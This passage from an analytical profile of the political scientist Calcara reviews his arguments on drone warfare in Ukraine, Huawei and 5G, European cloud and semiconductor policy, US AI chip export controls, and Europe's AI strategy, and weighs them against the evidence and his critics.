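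Calcara and his co-authors wrote little about such drones in these articles. They excluded the smallest types from the *Security Studies* analysis because short range and light payloads limit them, "at most, to the tactical level". In Ukraine, though, tactical effects have added up along a front of more than 1,000 km, where small drones do much of what artillery would otherwise do. The 600 kg minimum also excludes the Iranian-designed Shahed, which weighs about 200 kg and which Russia has launched in large numbers at Ukrainian cities and power plants. The analysis does not apply this minimum entirely consistently, since its evidence that air defences work includes more than 150 drones "of different categories" that Russian forces disabled in Syria.

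Small drones have not clearly favoured attack on the ground. Greenwood, a retired US Marine colonel, observes in *What Military Revolution?* that neither army in Ukraine has broken through the other's layered defences and kept advancing. He also cites a RUSI estimate that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets in 2024. Jamming, bad weather, difficult terrain and operator error all contributed. He takes the figure as a sign that people have exaggerated what drones can do. But such a drone may cost only a few hundred dollars, so one hit in four or five can be a very good return.

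Some former believers in a drone revolution have moved towards the sceptics. In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, the American military educators Salinas and LeVay (2026) withdrew the view they had held a year earlier, that drones were at the forefront of a military revolution. They now argue that drones look decisive in Ukraine because Russia failed to coordinate its ground forces and win control of the air, which left both armies in fixed positions as easy targets for drones. They compare this with medieval cavalry, which they say dominated because infantry had decayed.

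This is close to the view of Calcara and his co-authors that skill and supporting forces decide what a drone can achieve. Salinas and LeVay's argument is weaker as evidence because they offer no new data and say that reading military history changed their minds. Russia's advance on Kyiv failed in 2022, before small drones were so numerous, which supports their explanation. Since then, however, cause and effect may also have run the other way. Constant observation from the air has made it dangerous to gather troops and vehicles for an attack, so drones are probably one reason why neither army can manoeuvre. That would be a large change in warfare, but it would mostly help the defender.

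Strikes far behind the front are more encouraging for attackers. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones deep into Russia by truck and launched them at air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the fighting. The range of a border radar hardly matters if a drone takes off next to its target. The operation required long preparation and great secrecy, so it fits the idea of a contest between hiding and finding, although the drones did not have to get through an air defence network from outside, which is the test the *Security Studies* article uses.

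Greater autonomy could weaken one of the article's main arguments about mass attack. Calcara and colleagues expect defenders to jam the radio link between drone and pilot, provided that future drones still depend on one. Both armies in Ukraine have since used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and others with software that guides the last part of the flight after the signal fails. Defenders can't stop either kind by jamming the radio link, so they need physical defences such as guns, nets or interceptor drones, and the cost of each interception matters more.

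## What does he say about competition over AI and other digital technology?

In his research on digital technology, as in his work on weapons, Calcara asks whether governments or firms make the decisions in markets that matter for national security. American and Chinese companies lead in most of the technology Europe uses, and in his policy papers he advises Europe to concentrate on what its industry already does well and get the rest from others on the best terms available. Between September 2025 and November 2026, though, he gave increasing weight to the danger of this dependence.

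Calcara does this work mainly through his ERC project CODE, which has the very broad full title *Competition in the Digital Era: Technology and Geopolitics in the XXI Century*. VUB's entry for the project lists M. Javadi, Riccardo Bosticco, T. P. T. Pham and Jonata Anicetti as his collaborators but gives no research question or method. Calcara says he talks to engineers every day, which suggests that interviews are part of the method, as they were in his thesis. One result so far is *Shifting Grounds?*, a policy brief on the AI market by Calcara and Bosticco (2025), who acknowledge the ERC grant.

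VUB classes both CODE and his second project there, *The Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence*, as fundamental research, but his writing on AI itself has so far been mostly advice for policymakers.

### Huawei and 5G

Calcara made his fullest academic argument about digital technology before both projects, in *From Quiet to Noisy Politics* (2023). The paper compares how France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands reacted when the United States pressed its allies to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G networks. Huawei led the market, and none of the four countries had its own supplier.

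The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business usually gets its way on technical matters while the public ignores them ("quiet politics"), and loses influence once they become controversial. On that view, all four governments should have taken charge of 5G. Calcara expected this only in France and Britain, where power is concentrated and governments can settle their position quickly. In Italy and the Netherlands, several parties govern together and a quarrel can bring the government down, so he expected ministers to avoid one by leaving the decision to the telecoms companies.

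He added the distinction between public and private governance, which he had also used for arms firms. He expected officials and firms to coordinate informally where they have close informal ties, as in France and Italy, and to rely on formal rules and contracts in Britain and the Netherlands.

| | What Calcara expected | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| France | The government decides and coordinates informally with firms | The government first relied on the firms, then legislated despite their complaints |
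| Britain | The government decides through formal rules, with some influence from Parliament | The government limited Huawei's share, then banned it under pressure from its own MPs |
| Italy | The firms decide, with informal coordination | The firms decided at first, but the government intervened more from 2021 |
| Netherlands | The firms decide, under formal contracts | The firms decided, in close contact with the government |

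All four French operators had worked with Huawei on 5G. In December 2018 Orange, in which the state held 23%, said it would stop doing so in France, but the other three carried on. The government then turned to legislation. The Senate rejected its first attempt, but a law passed in summer 2019 lets the prime minister refuse 5G equipment on security grounds. The law doesn't name Huawei, but it is pushing the company out of the French market by 2028.

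In January 2020 the British government limited "high risk vendors" to 35% of the market. Conservative MPs rebelled, and that summer ministers decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks by 2027. BT and Vodafone had warned about the cost of switching suppliers, but their warnings had little effect.

The Dutch government, which was divided, set up a task force that included the three largest operators and then left the choice to them. One of them, KPN, had already decided to buy Huawei antennas but keep Huawei out of its core network.

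Calcara concludes that the evidence generally supports his argument, which is fair on the question of who decides. The evidence is weaker on how governments and firms deal with each other because, as he acknowledges, the Dutch relied on the kind of close contact he expected in France and Italy. Italy is also a problem, because he had said he would reject his hypothesis there if the executive took control, and in 2021 Mario Draghi's government repeatedly blocked possible 5G deals between Huawei and the operator Fastweb. Calcara points out that Draghi had an unusually broad majority, so the usual reason for delegating no longer applied. That is plausible, but it makes the state of the coalition at the time more important than the type of political system.

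Market size, which is prominent in his explanation of arms procurement, matters little here because large and small countries alike depended on Huawei. He acknowledges leaving out international pressure. This omission matters most for Britain, whose intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave it a strong reason of its own to exclude Huawei. Calcara has since returned to 5G in an article with Ivan Zaccagnini, which CSDS lists as *Unpacking the Target State Response to Wedging and Binding Strategies*. Wedging is a great power's attempt to split a rival's alliances, and binding is its attempt to hold its own together.

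### National clouds and a European one

Cloud computing lets customers rent processing power, storage and software over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of the European market, according to Calcara and Bosticco. Calcara's article on the subject, *European cloud computing policy: failing in Europe to succeed nationally?*, appeared in *West European Politics* in 2026. The title suggests that a common policy may fail while national governments get what they want.

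In *Shifting Grounds?*, Calcara and Bosticco describe a conflict that could produce this result. A cloud industry needs land, water, energy and computing power, which are spread unevenly across the 27 member states. Concentrating the industry would make economic sense, but smaller countries fear that France and Germany would gain most. To win agreement, the EU presents its initiatives as collections of national projects. Its "AI factories", where start-ups can develop and test models, are mainly grouped around national supercomputers.

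Every host country gets something this way, but the total remains small. The two authors put the EU's public AI computing capacity at about 57,000 accelerators, specialised chips that train and run AI models. Meta alone was planning the equivalent of almost 600,000. The European sites also use different proprietary hardware, so their capacity can't simply be added together.

Research on a related dispute supports the emphasis on national divisions. The EU set out to create a common security certificate for cloud services, but according to EUISS, the EU's institute for security studies, this technical exercise became a political fight over how to treat American providers. *'The sovereign cloud' in Europe* (2024) also finds diverging national preferences, but it identifies a struggle between the European Commission and the European Parliament over their powers as well. National interests are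 therefore probably only part of the explanation.

Calcara and Daniel Fiott also wrote *Counting on the Cloud?* (2025), a 40-page commissioned paper about NATO's use of cloud computing in its digital modernisation. Calcara published another paper on the same subject that year with The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies.

### Chips and choke points

In December 2025 Calcara, Joris Teer and Bosticco published *Autonomy or Indispensability?*, a paper on what the EU should aim for in semiconductors. Autonomy would mean making the chips Europe needs, while indispensability would mean controlling something other countries need too badly to risk cutting Europe off. According to Institut Montaigne, which published the paper, Calcara and his co-authors consider full autonomy unrealistic and pure dependence dangerous. They recommend "Allied Autonomy, European Indispensability", in which Europe secures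 its own choke points and relies on trusted partners for the rest.

The obvious European choke point is ASML, the Dutch company that leads the world in the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), Calcara and Zach Meyers, research director at the Brussels think tank CERRE, recount how Washington pressed the Netherlands to stop selling advanced machines to China, over ASML's objections. The United States reportedly considered using a rule that lets it control foreign goods made with American technology. The Dutch gave way even though ASML was indispensable, which shows the limits of a choke point as leverage. They conclude that Europe has leverage but struggles to use it collectively.

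Their paper is mainly about American export controls on AI chips. They distinguish three motives: denying technology to rivals, protecting American industry, and gaining something to bargain with. These motives conflict, which helps explain why the policy changes so often. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. By July it had decided to allow them again, reportedly in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 for a 25% fee. European governments worry that their own access could depend on a bargain between Washington and Beijing that they have no part in.

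Calcara and Meyers propose regular talks, joint crisis planning and a small, informal group on AI export controls. They also want the two sides to work together on legacy chips, older designs that both still make and that Chinese producers could drive out of the market. This is realistic because their interests overlap there, but it gives Washington little reason to consult Europe about the advanced chips that matter most for AI. The Atlantic Council's edition of the paper lists only Calcara as author.

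The AI risks the paper discusses are security risks, such as chip smuggling and the exposure of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. None of the publications CSDS lists for Calcara is about the risk of people losing control of advanced AI systems.

### Applications first

The "AI stack" is the set of layers that AI depends on, from chips and data centres to models and applications. In *Shifting Grounds?*, Calcara and Bosticco argue that Europe should put applications first. They cite estimates that a complete European stack would cost nearly €300 billion and take ten years, while Europe also has to pay for rearmament and climate policy.

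Calcara and Bosticco base the argument on two trends. Large cloud companies already make money selling AI models to their existing customers and can reinvest it in infrastructure, which makes them harder to catch. Computing is also getting cheaper. The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. They expect profits to move to applications as the layers beneath them become cheap and widely available, and point out that Spotify and SAP built successful products on foreign operating systems.

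They therefore want tax credits for companies that adopt AI, shared industrial and health data, and open standards that make it easy to change supplier. They accept that this will probably deepen Europe's dependence in the short term. Their price evidence is the weak point, because a steep fall in the cost of matching a 2022 model doesn't make the newest models cheap to build or guarantee access to them.

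By April 2026 Calcara was more concerned about scarcity than in the earlier brief, in which Europe could expect to buy ever cheaper computing from others. In *Shifting Frontiers* (Calcara, 2026), he identifies memory chips as the main bottleneck, particularly the high-bandwidth memory that AI needs. Production is concentrated in South Korea, which had reportedly sold its semiconductor capacity for the next two to three years. More efficient chips might not help, because cheaper computing can increase total demand. He recommends that European governments and firms combine their orders and work more closely with South Korea and Japan.

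Calcara still puts applications first, and uses healthcare as his example. Europe has universal health systems and rich patient data, and the planned European Health Data Space would make the data easier to use across borders. The difficulty is getting organisations to use AI for important work. The share of European firms using AI rose from about 7–8% in 2021 to roughly 20% in 2025, but they use it mostly for marketing, sales and administration, and many firms never get beyond a pilot.

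Another part of the brief is outdated. Calcara relied on analysts who thought that advances in frontier models, the most capable systems available, were becoming incremental. These models have since continued to improve quickly, including in mathematics and programming. This progress doesn't refute the case for applications, but it makes access to the best models more valuable, so dependence on the companies that own them is more serious.

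### Nvidia and "The AI Storm"

In *The AI Storm*, published on 23 November 2026, Calcara calls for a flexible strategy in which Europe puts most of its resources into the parts of the stack where its industry is strong and invests in the others to reduce its dependence gradually. The advice to invest in the other parts is more prominent than it was in 2025.

Calcara starts from a *Financial Times* editorial about three shocks to the AI industry: the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, investors' doubts about the returns on AI infrastructure, and opposition to new data centres in the American midterm elections. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports about personal relationships raised questions about the company's governance and ties to China. Calcara concludes that Europe should promote more balanced ways of running technology companies. He also wants governments to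 be open about the burdens AI will place on people, and thinks Europe's economic and political model could give it an advantage over the United States in both respects.

Nvidia reinstated Huang the day the brief appeared, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (November 2026). The search for a successor that the brief describes was therefore already over. Calcara's point about governance still holds, and the return probably strengthens it, since the board went less than two weeks without its founder. The board also cited input from the US government when it said the return posed no national security risk, which shows how closely Europe's main supplier of AI chips is tied to Washington.

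The reinstatement gives less support to the idea that European governance is an advantage. Calcara himself links Nvidia's quick decisions to a structure in which dozens of executives reported directly to Huang, and its success to Huang's vision. A more balanced company might have avoided the crisis but grown more slowly.

### The case for more European computing

Calcara's critics think he underrates computing power. Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe falling behind in AI, challenges the kind of optimism that *Shifting Grounds?* expresses about falling costs. Europe 2031 argues that Europe drew the wrong lesson in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the best American models at low cost. It argues that efficient methods don't replace chips, because developers with more chips can find more of these methods. DeepSeek itself made less progress because there were chips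 China couldn't import.

Calcara and Bosticco put Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 4% in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year* that a coalition including the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants that share to reach 15% by 2030. It would have to rise almost fourfold while the world total was also growing. *Europe's AI Imperative* (2025), from the Technical University of Munich, also calls for a rapid expansion of chip production and supercomputing.

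Others want Europe to have its own models. Balland and Renda (2023), in *Why we need a United Europe of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that without viable European systems, Europe will have to accept the cultural and ethical values built into foreign ones. Calcara's own work supplies some of the best evidence for another argument, based on security. He and Meyers report Trump's statement that Nvidia's most advanced chips would be reserved for American firms. A government willing to withhold chips from allies might also withhold models, and a European hospital or factory that had built its systems on an American model would then struggle to keep them running.

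Calcara can reply that European models would not end the dependence, since the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" would rely heavily on American-designed chips. That is only a partial answer, because chips already installed in Europe would keep working after an export ban, whereas a foreign company can cut off access to its model overnight.

His better reply is about money. The European Commission expects the expansion of data centres to cost €200 billion by 2036, mostly from private investors. According to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction on AI*, large American cloud companies are spending that much in a single quarter of 2026. The scenario also calls for Europe to be selective and concentrate funds on areas such as energy, semiconductors and data centres. Calcara therefore agrees with the scenario that Europe can't copy the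 whole American industry, but disagrees about how much computing capacity Europe needs to own. That depends largely on how far Europe can trust the United States to keep selling it capacity.
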